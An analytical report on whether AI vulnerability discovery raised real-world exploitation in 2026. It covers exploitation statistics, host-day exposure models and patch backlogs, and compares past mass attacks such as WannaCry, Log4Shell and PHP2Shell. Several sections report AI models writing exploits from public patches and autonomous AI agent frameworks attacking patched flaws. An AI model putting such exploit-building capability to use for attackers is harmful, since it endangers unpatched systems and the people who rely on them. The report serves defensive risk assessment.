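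Definitions of a zero-day also differ. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available. Mosk counts it as one if the first evidence of an attack came on or before the day the CVE record was published. Suppose a company releases a patch on 1 March, the first attack follows on 5 March, and the CVE record appears on 10 March. Mosk would call the flaw a zero-day, and Google would call it an n-day. The labels would be reversed if the CVE record appeared on 1 March and the patch on 10 March.

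None of these records is well suited to detecting the change people fear most, attackers exploiting a flaw within hours of its patch. CISA lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack, so an attack that began after six hours and one that began after two days could have the same listing date. Mosk could not estimate the delay before exploitation, because only five of the Glasswing firms' flaws from the months after the launch were first exploited within 90 days after disclosure.

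In tests, AI models are already that fast. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. Epoch AI also had the open-weight model GLM-5.3 develop attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public when each came out. But public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

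### Attackers' own use of AI

In May 2026, Google reported what SiliconANGLE (2026) called the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several criminal groups planning a mass attack together. They had a script that bypassed two-factor authentication (such as a code sent to a phone after the password is entered) in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web.

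The script worked only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error: the developer had written an exception that let the program trust a user without the second check. Fuzzing tends to miss this kind of error because nothing crashes. A language model can sometimes find it by inferring what the developer intended and comparing that with what the code does.

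Google was highly confident that an AI model helped to find the flaw and build the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The exploit script contained long explanatory notes, tidy textbook formatting and a CVSS score that the model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

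The plan seems to have failed. Google reported the flaw to the software's developers, who fixed it. Google believes it may have prevented the mass attack, and SiliconANGLE adds that mistakes in the criminals' implementation probably hindered it. The case shows that by May criminals had the intention and much of the ability to carry out a mass attack with AI's help, but it doesn't show that they had succeeded.

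Google's May report also found that groups linked to China and North Korea were using AI to look for flaws. One group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse CVE records and check example exploits. Google thinks this gave the group a larger collection of exploits than it could practically manage without AI. These flaws were already known, so a count of flaws that AI discovered would not include this work.

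By November, Google and Mandiant had seen an AI system exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Markovic (2026) reports in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that attackers used a framework that exploited already patched flaws with no human input. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that both state-backed groups and criminals were using systems of several AI agents to speed up intrusions. These reports establish that such attacks happen, but not how common they are.

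### From few attacks to low danger

CyberScoop drew a broad conclusion from VulnCheck's figures in the headline of *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, which continues "but the threat level has not changed". *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's narrower claim that AI was, for now, helping research more than exploitation.

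The broad conclusion is that AI's ability to find flaws is not very dangerous, because attackers rarely use the flaws it finds. This would follow if three things were true:

- Attackers would have had as little use for these flaws if defenders had not found them.
- The records include the flaws that attackers find with AI.
- Attackers already had models as capable as the defenders' models.

All three are doubtful.

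Defenders usually fix a flaw before they publish it, so an attacker who reads about it can use it only on unpatched machines. An attacker who finds the flaw first can use it against every reachable machine, because no patch exists yet. For example, the absence of known attacks after wolfSSL's certificate-forgery flaw was patched is weak evidence of what a criminal could have done with it a month before the patch.

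Attackers also don't publish the flaws they find with AI, and the "AI-found" label in VulnCheck's data comes from public credits and lists of disclosures. Suppose that criminals found 50 flaws with AI this year and used 20 of them. When a security company detected one of these attacks, the CVE record would probably credit that company. VulnCheck would still count 14 exploited flaws among the 1,061 labeled AI-found, a rate of 1.3%. That rate covers flaws that defenders found with AI, so it can't measure the danger from flaws that attackers find with it.

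VulnCheck's 1.3% also leaves out AI-assisted attacks on flaws that people found. The figure could be the same even if models had written the exploits used in every n-day attack in 2026.

The biggest problem is that most of the data predate attackers' access to a capable model. Until the summer, only Anthropic and the organisations it selected could use Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model close to it at building exploits, came out in August. VulnCheck's data stop in June. Mosk's comparison with large non-Chinese firms uses flaws published up to May, and the latest flaws in Lbath and colleagues' analysis of CISA's catalogue date from mid-July. Google's figures run to the end of August, so they cover only the first days after GLM-5.3's release. We would expect low exploitation before attackers have a capable model, whether or not the model is dangerous in their hands.

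The evidence counts against the claim that more published flaws quickly lead to proportionally more attacks. The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose sharply with no clear rise in exploited flaws, and VulnCheck's new entries grew by 10% while CVE records grew by 45%. In Google's data, however, the number of exploited flaws nearly kept pace with disclosures. Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, about 0.27% of that year's CVE records if we extend Lbath and colleagues' count for January to October to the full year. The figure for 2026 was 0.23%. Google does not attribute the growth in exploited flaws to AI-found flaws, and attackers who use AI to analyze patches could produce that growth without them.

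Lbath and colleagues leave two explanations open. Defenders may have kept up with more flaws, and more serious ones. Or attackers may not yet be using these systems on a large scale, or may be using them in ways that don't appear in the catalogues. Only the first explanation would be a reason for some confidence about 2027.

### VulnCheck's "overhyped" verdict

Garrity concluded in July that AI-assisted discovery and the newest models' abilities had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". He based this on the 1.3%, the single exploited flaw among Anthropic's 126, and the steady number of flaws attacked soon after publication. Garrity does not dismiss the risk, and calls the impact so far "real but modest". He also argues that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. VulnCheck sells data on exploited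 vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize exploitation, but its figures are specific enough for others to check against CISA's catalogue and Mosk's study.

One reply is that the warnings were about a period that had barely begun. In April, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) predicted that AI would eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, but that there would be a "critical window of risk" during the transition. deSouza runs Google Cloud's security business, which sells protection against that risk. A quiet first half of 2026 is compatible with this forecast, but almost any quiet period would be, so the forecast would be more useful if deSouza had said when the window should close.

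Google's later figures, which show a fourfold rise in attacks on high-risk flaws, are stronger counterevidence. By November, an AI system was also exploiting patched flaws by itself. But the rise in attacks began before comparable models were widely available, and nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

Mosk's results support part of Garrity's case, since the firms with Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws without a detectable rise in attacks. Mosk also warns that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on the relative abilities of attackers and defenders. This is a reason to give defenders early access, but it also means that results from the early-access period may not predict what happens later.

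It is therefore fair to call predictions of a wave of attacks within weeks of the April announcement "overhyped", but it is too early to say the same of how dangerous the models are. The answer also depends on which ability people mean, because VulnCheck's rates concern discovery, while most of the worrying evidence from attackers concerns exploits for flaws that were already public.

Better evidence should be available by the end of December, when flaws published in September 2026, the first full month after GLM-5.3's release, will have been public for three months. Chinese firms can use GLM-5.3 too, so they will no longer serve as a comparison group that lacks a comparable model. Researchers could compare types of flaw instead. If AI is making attackers more capable, attacks should increase much more on flaws that used to be too difficult to exploit than on easy ones.

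## How many systems are exposed, and for how long

A flaw's exposure is the daily number of vulnerable, unpatched systems that attackers can reach, added up over time. The unit is the host-day, or one such system for one day. Ten systems exposed for 30 days and 300 systems exposed for one day both total 300 host-days.

Neither CVSS scores nor catalogues of exploited flaws include it.

### Finding the vulnerable machines

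Researchers can count exposed systems with an internet scan, in which a computer contacts every public address and records which programs answer. Many programs also report their version when they connect to a server. *RPKI* (2024) used this to study software that helps network operators reject false routes for internet traffic. The researchers set up their own server and logged the version of every program that contacted it. Of these installations, 41.2% ran a version with a severe flaw (CVSS of 7.0 or higher) that had been public for more than a year.

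Version numbers can mislead, though. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reports that Adobe Reader 9.4.4 still displayed an earlier version number, so a patched machine could look unpatched. Scans also miss programs that don't accept outside connections, such as browsers and document readers. To study those programs, Nappa and colleagues used records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows machines, covering 1,593 flaws in ten programs over five years. These records leave out everyone without Symantec's software and don't show when somebody uninstalls a vulnerable program.

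Estimates of how long systems stay exposed can depend heavily on the method. An earlier study used the logs of Google's web servers and found that 97% of active copies of Chrome had the new version within 21 days of its release. Nappa and colleagues found that it typically took 246 days to patch 90% of vulnerable machines. They attribute most of the difference to installed copies that people rarely used, which seldom show up in server logs. An attacker who waits for people to visit a malicious website will mostly reach active copies. But Nappa and colleagues also demonstrated two attacks that work through forgotten copies, so the 246-day figure is relevant too.

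A vulnerable library is even harder to find because it sits inside other programs. A dependency graph shows which programs include which libraries, but few organisations have a complete one. *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) describes staff who had to write their own scripts to search machines for the files of Log4j, the logging library with the Log4Shell flaw. Such a search may still miss library code that a developer has copied into another product under a different name.

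Reachability also depends on where the attacker is. A scan from outside a company's network finds only the machines that an outsider can reach, but an intruder already inside can reach many others.

### Host-days and patching half-lives

The number of unpatched machines falls as people install the fix. Nappa and colleagues found that half of the vulnerable machines had the patch after a median of 27 days for versions that updated silently, and 41 days for versions that needed the user to act. If patching is exponential, the number of vulnerable machines halves again in each further period of the same length, and the total exposure is:

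host-days = number of hosts × half-life ÷ 0.693

For a million hosts:

silent updates: 1,000,000 × 27 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 39 million host-days

manual updates: 1,000,000 × 41 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 59 million host-days

Silent updates therefore remove about a third of the exposure. How much they help against a particular attack depends on when it starts:

| Days after the patch | Still unpatched, silent updates | Still unpatched, manual updates |
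|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 98% |
| 7 | 84% | 89% |
| 30 | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 10% | 22% |

Silent updates make almost no difference against an attacker who is ready on the first day, but by day 90 they have more than halved the number of targets. Exploits have often appeared before most machines were patched. Nappa and colleagues could date an exploit for 54 of the flaws they studied, and the median share of machines patched by that date was at most 14%.

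The figures of 39 and 59 million are probably too low. The half-lives leave out the 22% of cases in which the patch never reached half of the machines during the study. Patching also slows down more than an exponential curve does. Chrome patches reached half of the vulnerable machines in 15 days. On an exponential curve they would have reached 90% after 50 days, but they took 246. For a million machines, the exponential curve gives a total of 22 million host-days, while a curve through both of Chrome's actual milestones gives about 68 million by day 246, when a tenth of the machines are still unpatched.

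The data are also more than ten years old, and automatic updates have become more common since. The half-lives are more useful for showing how the calculation works than for estimating exposure in 2026.

### A thousand plugins and one library

Ranking AI systems by the exposure their flaws create can reverse their ranking by number of flaws found. Suppose one system finds 1,000 flaws, each in a different website plugin that 500 sites use. That makes 500,000 vulnerable installations, or about 30 million host-days if the number still vulnerable halves every 41 days. A second system finds a single flaw in a library that two billion devices use. If an attacker could reach and exploit only 1% of those devices, that flaw would produce about 1.2 billion host-days at the same half-life, 40 times as many as the 1,000 plugin flaws combined. The totals would be equal if the attacker could reach and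 exploit one device in 4,000.

The wolfSSL flaw is a real case of this kind. Billions of devices use the library, but nobody has published an estimate of how many an attacker could reach. An attacker could forge only certificates with one common type of digital signature, so a device was at risk only if it ran an affected version and relied on wolfSSL to check such certificates. An attacker who controls a café's wireless network might be able to redirect a few dozen devices to a fake server, while one who controls an internet provider's equipment might be able to redirect millions.

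An internet scan would help little here, because it finds devices that accept connections, and the devices at risk are mostly ones that connect to servers.

The other unknown is how long devices stay vulnerable, since many small devices get updates late or never. With a half-life of one year instead of 41 days, each device would contribute about 527 host-days instead of 59. We therefore can't tell from "billions of devices" alone whether the wolfSSL flaw had far more exposure than thousands of ordinary flaws or fairly little.

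Host-days also count all machines equally, so a day of access to a server holding a hospital's patient records counts the same as a day of access to an internet-connected light bulb.

### Shared dependencies

A flaw in a shared library appears in every product that includes the library, and the makers rarely release their fixes at the same time. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The two fixes for a flaw came out a median of 11 days apart, and at most 118 days apart. Anyone who studied the first fix could attack the second program before its users had a patch.

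One machine can also contain the same flaw several times. About half of the people who had Adobe's Flash plugin also had Adobe Air, which came with its own copy of Flash. Someone who updated the plugin might reasonably have thought the problem was solved, while the copy in Air stayed vulnerable.

When many organisations depend on few suppliers, large disasters become more likely even if the average number of victims stays the same. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a different product, and each product has a 1% chance this year of an attack that hits all its users. Attacks will hit ten companies on average, and the chance that they hit all 1,000 is practically zero. If all 1,000 companies use the same product, with the same 1% risk, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000 victims at once.

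An attack on some suppliers can also spread to customers who never had the vulnerable program. If a company manages 2,000 customers' computers from one vulnerable server, a scan for the flaw would count one exposed system, but an attacker who takes over that server may be able to send malicious software to all of those computers, as happened in some past mass attacks.

Concentration also has an advantage, because one supplier can protect everybody with one fix. This works best when the supplier runs the software itself and customers have nothing to install. With a library such as wolfSSL, each device maker has to add the fix to its own product, and the owners then have to install it.

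### Repair as a queue

A patch has to exist before anyone can install it, and the people who write patches can handle only so many reports. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models repair as a queue:

change in backlog = findings worth fixing that arrive − fixes completed

The number of fixes cannot exceed the team's capacity. If findings keep arriving faster than that, the backlog grows without limit. The arrival rate is:

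share worth fixing × speed-up from AI × normal rate of discovery × undiscovered flaws

Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered flaws, half of them worth fixing. People normally find 0.1% of the remaining flaws each day, so the developers receive about one worth fixing every two days. If they can fix two a day, they can keep up with a fourfold speed-up in discovery. With an eightfold speed-up, four arrive each day at first, so the backlog grows by two a day.

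Whether the developers ever clear the backlog depends on how many new flaws they add. If they add none, the supply of flaws runs down. The backlog peaks at about 77 after three months, and the developers clear it after about 200 days. If they add six new flaws a day, findings worth fixing eventually arrive at three a day, and the backlog never stops growing. In Faghani's equations, faster discovery with AI makes the overload start sooner but doesn't change that long-run rate.

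Faghani also assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing what to fix first, and that an intruder can spread more easily to systems with a large backlog. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with a few central hubs and an eightfold speed-up. Doubling repair capacity left 66% of the systems compromised, weighted by importance. Weakening the connections between systems by 60% left 83% compromised, and doing both left 62%. These percentages are illustrative because Faghani chose the inputs instead of measuring them.

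The simulation also makes faster discovery look worse than it may be, because it assumes that only flaws someone has found and reported can lead to an attack. In reality, attackers may find flaws that defenders have missed, and may not know about flaws that defenders have reported privately. The queue describes the developers' workload well, but inferring danger from that workload requires evidence that attackers know about the flaws in the queue.

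### How many reports get fixed

The backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects is growing quickly. By 22 May 2026, the company had sent 1,596 reports and knew of 97 patches, which left about 1,500 reports unfixed. By 2 November, about 4,460 of its 5,087 reports were unfixed. Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

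Other programmes have done much better. Lbath and colleagues compared the shares of reports that led to a fix:

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm first | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
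| Google Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Google's Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |

Google has published fewer than a hundred reports from Big Sleep, its AI agent that searches for flaws. Anthropic and Patch the Planet, which the security company Trail of Bits runs, send reports in bulk. syzbot and OSS-Fuzz are fuzzing services that existed before language models could find flaws. syzbot's 26% fix rate therefore shows that maintainers were leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI added more.

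We can't tell from the table whether review caused the fivefold difference in how often reports led to a fix. Anthropic sends the firms its most severe findings first, and maintainers have more reason to fix those. The reports that went out directly may also include false alarms, which need no fix. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports.

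Anthropic sent more than two thirds of its reports after 22 May, so many may still be open because they are recent. That can't explain all the open reports, though. Even if all 629 known patches had been for the 1,596 reports it had sent by that date, 61% of those reports would still have been open more than five months later. Unannounced fixes could lower that share somewhat.

Companies that search their own code avoid much of this queue. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used one of its products to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

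Repair times are usually reported as a median, which covers only flaws that suppliers have fixed. The median can therefore stay steady while unfixed flaws accumulate. A team that fixes all 100 of its reports in about 100 days each has a median of about 100 days. If it then gets 1,000 reports and fixes 100 of them at the same speed, the median stays the same, but 900 reports remain open. Lbath and colleagues studied reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software suppliers, and found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Mosk also found suppliers' repair times unchanged.

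Once a patch is out, there is a second delay before system owners install it. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. These are the flaws that owners have most reason to fix. If developers release patches faster, owners will have more to install, and exposure will fall only if owners keep up.

### Attacks built from patches

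Attackers can find a flaw by studying the published patch that fixes it. If the patch adds a check on the length of a message, for instance, they may infer that the old version mishandled messages that were too long. They then work out an input that the new version rejects and the old one accepts.

Turning a security patch into a working exploit used to take an expert days or weeks. Xiao and colleagues tested how fast AI models could do it, using 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview was given the changed code, but not the developers' tests or the original bug report. It made the unpatched version crash for 14 of the 18 patches and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The test ran the JavaScript component by itself, without the browser's other defences.

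Firefox's code is public, and developers add fixes to it before users get the new version. The median gap for these patches was 19 days. For a million users, that adds 19 million host-days before anyone can install the update, about as much as the difference between silent and manual updates in the earlier example. GLM-5.3's attacks on six Firefox releases used such gaps. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the victim only had to click once.

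Keeping the source code secret gives only limited protection. Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with 21 patches for the core of Windows, giving the model only the compiled program. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave a limited account full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model could trigger 13 of those. Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11.

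Attackers may not need the patch to find a flaw. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the fix was public. Developers who prepare a fix in private therefore have to keep its subject secret as well as its details.

The most exposed machines are the ones that owners can't patch quickly. Xiao and colleagues name industrial control systems, medical devices and small connected devices, which may have to wait for a maintenance window or for the manufacturer. A defender's discovery can increase the danger to these devices for a while, because the patch may let anyone who can study it exploit a flaw that previously only people who had found it themselves could use. Holding the patch back would protect these owners only as long as no attacker found the same flaw, and it would leave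 everyone else without a fix.

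## What past mass attacks had in common

We can test all these measures against past attacks. A good measure would have been high for the flaws that later caused great harm and low for the rest, ideally on the day of disclosure, when defenders had to decide how urgently to act.

Testing a measure only on famous attacks would be too easy, because one that rated every flaw as dangerous would pass. A fair test also needs flaws that people feared but that did less harm, such as BlueKeep in 2019 and PHP2Shell in October 2026, and disasters that needed no new flaw.

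### WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue is an exploit that the US National Security Agency developed for a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, so anyone could use it. The flaw scored 8.1 under version 3.0 of CVSS, which is high but not critical, because the raters judged the attack to be complex.

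On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself), began infecting computers. It broke in with EternalBlue, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Britain's National Audit Office (2017), in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, reported that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The outbreak slowed within hours because a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that the worm checked before doing damage. The Audit Office thought the disruption could have been worse without this lucky find.

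A worm's speed depends heavily on how reliable its exploit is. If each infected machine infects one more every hour, a single infection grows to about 262,000 in 18 hours:

2¹⁸ = 262,144

Now suppose that each machine makes the same number of attempts, but only one in twenty works. The number of infections then grows by 5% an hour, and after 18 hours there are two or three:

1.05¹⁸ ≈ 2.4

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military, which had hidden the program in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting package that many Ukrainian companies used. Once inside a network, NotPetya used EternalBlue and also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines, which let it log in to patched machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to get their files back. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000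 PCs. Rough estimates put the total damage at more than $10 billion, according to the White House, and WannaCry's at up to $4 billion, according to the risk-modelling firm Cyence.

The two attacks used the same flaw, with the same severity score, and owners had more time to install the patch before the second attack, NotPetya. NotPetya still seems to have done more damage, because its makers wanted to destroy data and because it could use stolen passwords to spread to patched computers. No measure of the flaw alone could have predicted that difference.

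### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Both of these flaws were in open-source libraries that a great many products include.

Heartbleed, disclosed on 7 April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL. It let anyone read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory per request, as often as they liked, without leaving a trace in ordinary logs. The memory might contain passwords or the private key that proves a website's identity. The flaw scored 5.0, or medium, under version 2 of CVSS, then in use, because an attacker could read only part of the server's data and could not change anything. The US National Vulnerability Database added a note to its entry advising users to consider what the affected server was protecting. The flaw scores 7.5 under version 3.1.

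Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24 to 55% of popular secure websites were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed. In the network traffic they had, they found no attacks before the bug was disclosed, but attempts began within a day of disclosure and came from almost 700 sources. Owners of the biggest sites patched very quickly. Known thefts include about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. The security firm TrustedSec said intruders also used Heartbleed to get into Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain that lost the records of 4.5 million patients. The true harm could be much larger, since most victims had no logs to check.

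Log4Shell became public on 9 December 2021 and received the maximum severity score, 10.0. When the Log4j library recorded text containing a certain kind of instruction, it would fetch code from an address in the text and run it. An attacker only had to get that text recorded, for example by typing it into a login form. Memory randomisation did not stop the attack because the flaw was in the library's logic, not its handling of memory. An official at CISA estimated that the flaw affected hundreds of millions of devices.

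In *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022), a US government panel, was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had used the Log4j flaw less than many experts predicted. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. But it also noted that nobody had good data on how often attackers used the flaw, so these findings are weaker evidence than they sound. Responding to the flaw took a lot of work regardless, and one federal department spent 33,000 hours on it, about 16 years of work for one person.

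Almost no measure fits Log4Shell well. It had the highest possible severity score, enormous exposure and an exploit that beginners could use, yet its known harm was far below NotPetya's. The quick response must have helped limit the harm. Attackers also had to work out which input each product would record, and they could not reach many of the affected devices.

### MOVEit

Organisations use the program MOVEit Transfer to exchange sensitive files. From 27 May 2023, during a US holiday weekend, a criminal group called Cl0p used a previously unknown flaw in the program to copy files from servers around the world. The maker, Progress Software, disclosed the flaw and released a patch on 31 May.

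Only about 2,500 of these servers were reachable from the internet. Over the four days before the patch, the exposure was about:

2,500 × 4 = 10,000 host-days

That is far fewer than the 39 million host-days in the earlier example of a million machines with silent updates. But the security company Emsisoft eventually counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and about 95 million people, or 38,000 people per server. There were more victims than servers because many organisations had passed their data to a supplier that used MOVEit. For example, the BBC and British Airways lost staff data through Zellis, their payroll provider.

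The files Cl0p wanted were on the servers it broke into, so it did not need to move through its victims' networks. It had also prepared well, as the investigation firm Kroll found signs that the group was already experimenting with the flaw in July 2021.

### BlueKeep

BlueKeep, a flaw in the Windows service for controlling a computer remotely, looked like a second EternalBlue. An attacker could exploit it without a password or any action by a user, and Microsoft warned that a worm could spread as WannaCry had. Its severity score was 9.8 out of 10. Microsoft released a patch on 14 May 2019, even for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting years before.

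Two weeks later, the researcher Robert Graham scanned the internet and found about 950,000 vulnerable machines. Rapid7 had found a similar number at the time of WannaCry, when about 800,000 Windows machines offered file sharing to the whole internet. Owners were also slow to patch. The security ratings company BitSight reported that the number of vulnerable machines fell by only 17% in June.

No worm appeared, but a public exploit was added to the Metasploit collection in September, and attackers used it that autumn to install cryptocurrency-mining software. The exploit often crashed its target instead of taking it over. The researcher Kevin Beaumont noticed the attacks because his decoy machines kept crashing.

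Of the cases here, these two Windows flaws come closest to a natural experiment. Worms could spread through both, both had a patch, and their exposure to the internet was similar. BlueKeep had the higher severity score. The clearest difference is that criminals had a reliable exploit for the flaw behind EternalBlue within a month of the patch, while the public exploit for BlueKeep took nearly four months and worked badly. This is only one pair, though, and large companies may also have learned from WannaCry to patch this kind of flaw quickly.

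### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, which runs on about 70% of websites (Whittaker, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, 2026). The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes both. One occurs when a request reaches its memory limit at a particular moment, so that PHP leaves half-finished data behind and later treats it as valid. On servers that run PHP inside the Apache web server, an outsider could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran, and researchers took over such a server with its default settings. The other flaw leaves PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

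A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024 while fixing something else. Nobody knew a way to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that an attacker could use the problem to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The fix then became the security team's top priority because the flaw, unchanged since 2024, now had an exploit.

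The identifiers of the two flaws leaked on 20 October, a day before the patch. That evening, CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), the advisory for the EU's institutions, gave a CVSS score of 9.2 but no other technical details. The security company watchTowr rated the flaws 10.0, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Defenders therefore had to decide what to do with little more than a severity score and a rough idea of how many websites use PHP. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Some Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services.

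#### Attempts and successes

The first counts of attacks were alarming. Cloudflare's chief executive reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. Confirmed successes were much rarer:

| Observer | Attempts | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, by 22 October | Millions | None reported |
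| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, by 26 October | More than 50,000 | None reported |
| Adel Karimi of Perplexity, by 26 October | Not given | 35, on decoys set up to make the attack easy |
| GreyNoise, 21 to 28 October | 209,276 | 2, on its own vulnerable decoys |

The last row comes from GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running tally by a company that watches internet scanning. Both successful attempts came from the same address. Two successes in 209,276 attempts is about one in 100,000, but that is not the exploit's success rate, because many of the attempts may have hit decoys that no exploit could have taken over.

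Some early reports of real break-ins turned out to be wrong. Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but withdrew the claim two days later, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Sophos, another security company, also retracted a report of a successful attack. CISA added both flaws to its KEV catalogue on 26 October, although SC Media UK knew of no public report that day of a successful attack on a real organisation. CISA's rules allow this because they count attempted attacks as exploitation. A count of exploited flaws would therefore not distinguish PHP2Shell from EternalBlue.

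Later accounts differ in tone. In *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, Ferreira (2026) wrote in a headline on 4 November that the exploit "ravages servers", which is hard to reconcile with the figures from a week earlier. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) was still asking on 3 December whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

#### Why mass exploitation did not follow at once

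The best-supported explanation is that the flaws were hard to exploit on ordinary servers. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had expected attackers to move much faster. Memory randomisation stopped many attempts. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quotes VulnCheck's head of exploit development, who called many of the circulating exploits "garbage and nonfunctional". Most worked only on test machines or unusual configurations.

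Another explanation is that defenders acted in time. The PHP developers had planned to get fixes secretly to the largest web hosts before the public release. The secrecy largely held, and Whittaker credits it with protecting many servers. The security researcher Troy Hunt doubts this explanation. In *Weekly Update 527*, Hunt (2026) points out that a huge number of neglected websites that nobody patched were also unharmed. If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers would have taken over those sites first.

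The exposure figures support Hunt. On 22 October the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on a fixed one, so only about 2.4% had visibly updated. Some of the 41 million were probably safe, since version numbers can mislead and a filter in front of a website can block the attack, but attackers still had plenty of targets. Patching may have protected the large hosts, where a successful attack would have done the most damage, but it doesn't explain why the rest survived.

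Successful attacks may also have gone unreported. Amazon saw attempts from 17 October, four days before the patch, and Whittaker infers that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Such attackers would choose their targets carefully and try to avoid notice. That could explain why a few break-ins would go unreported, but it is unlikely to explain why thousands would.

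The obstacles may be temporary. By 23 October VulnCheck had a way around memory randomisation, and a few days later Trail of Bits, a security firm, had an exploit that its chief executive called "production-grade". He said it worked on busy servers with normal settings and gave an attacker full control of the machine. Neither company had published its method. Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, told Greig that attackers were scanning the whole internet for vulnerable servers, so they probably had lists of targets ready in case a good exploit appeared.

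### Disasters without a new flaw

In February 2024, intruders shut down much of the American system for medical payments by attacking Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for hospitals and pharmacies. Andrew Witty, who ran its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the intruders had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that did not require a second form of identification. Nine days later they encrypted the company's systems. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and put the attack's cost for the year at about $3 billion. It estimated that the attack had affected 190 million people, twice as many as the MOVEit attack.

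The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 was an accident, not an attack. CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, sent its customers an update that made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and their machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. NotPetya had also started with a supplier's update, and in both cases customers had let one company change the software on all their machines at once.

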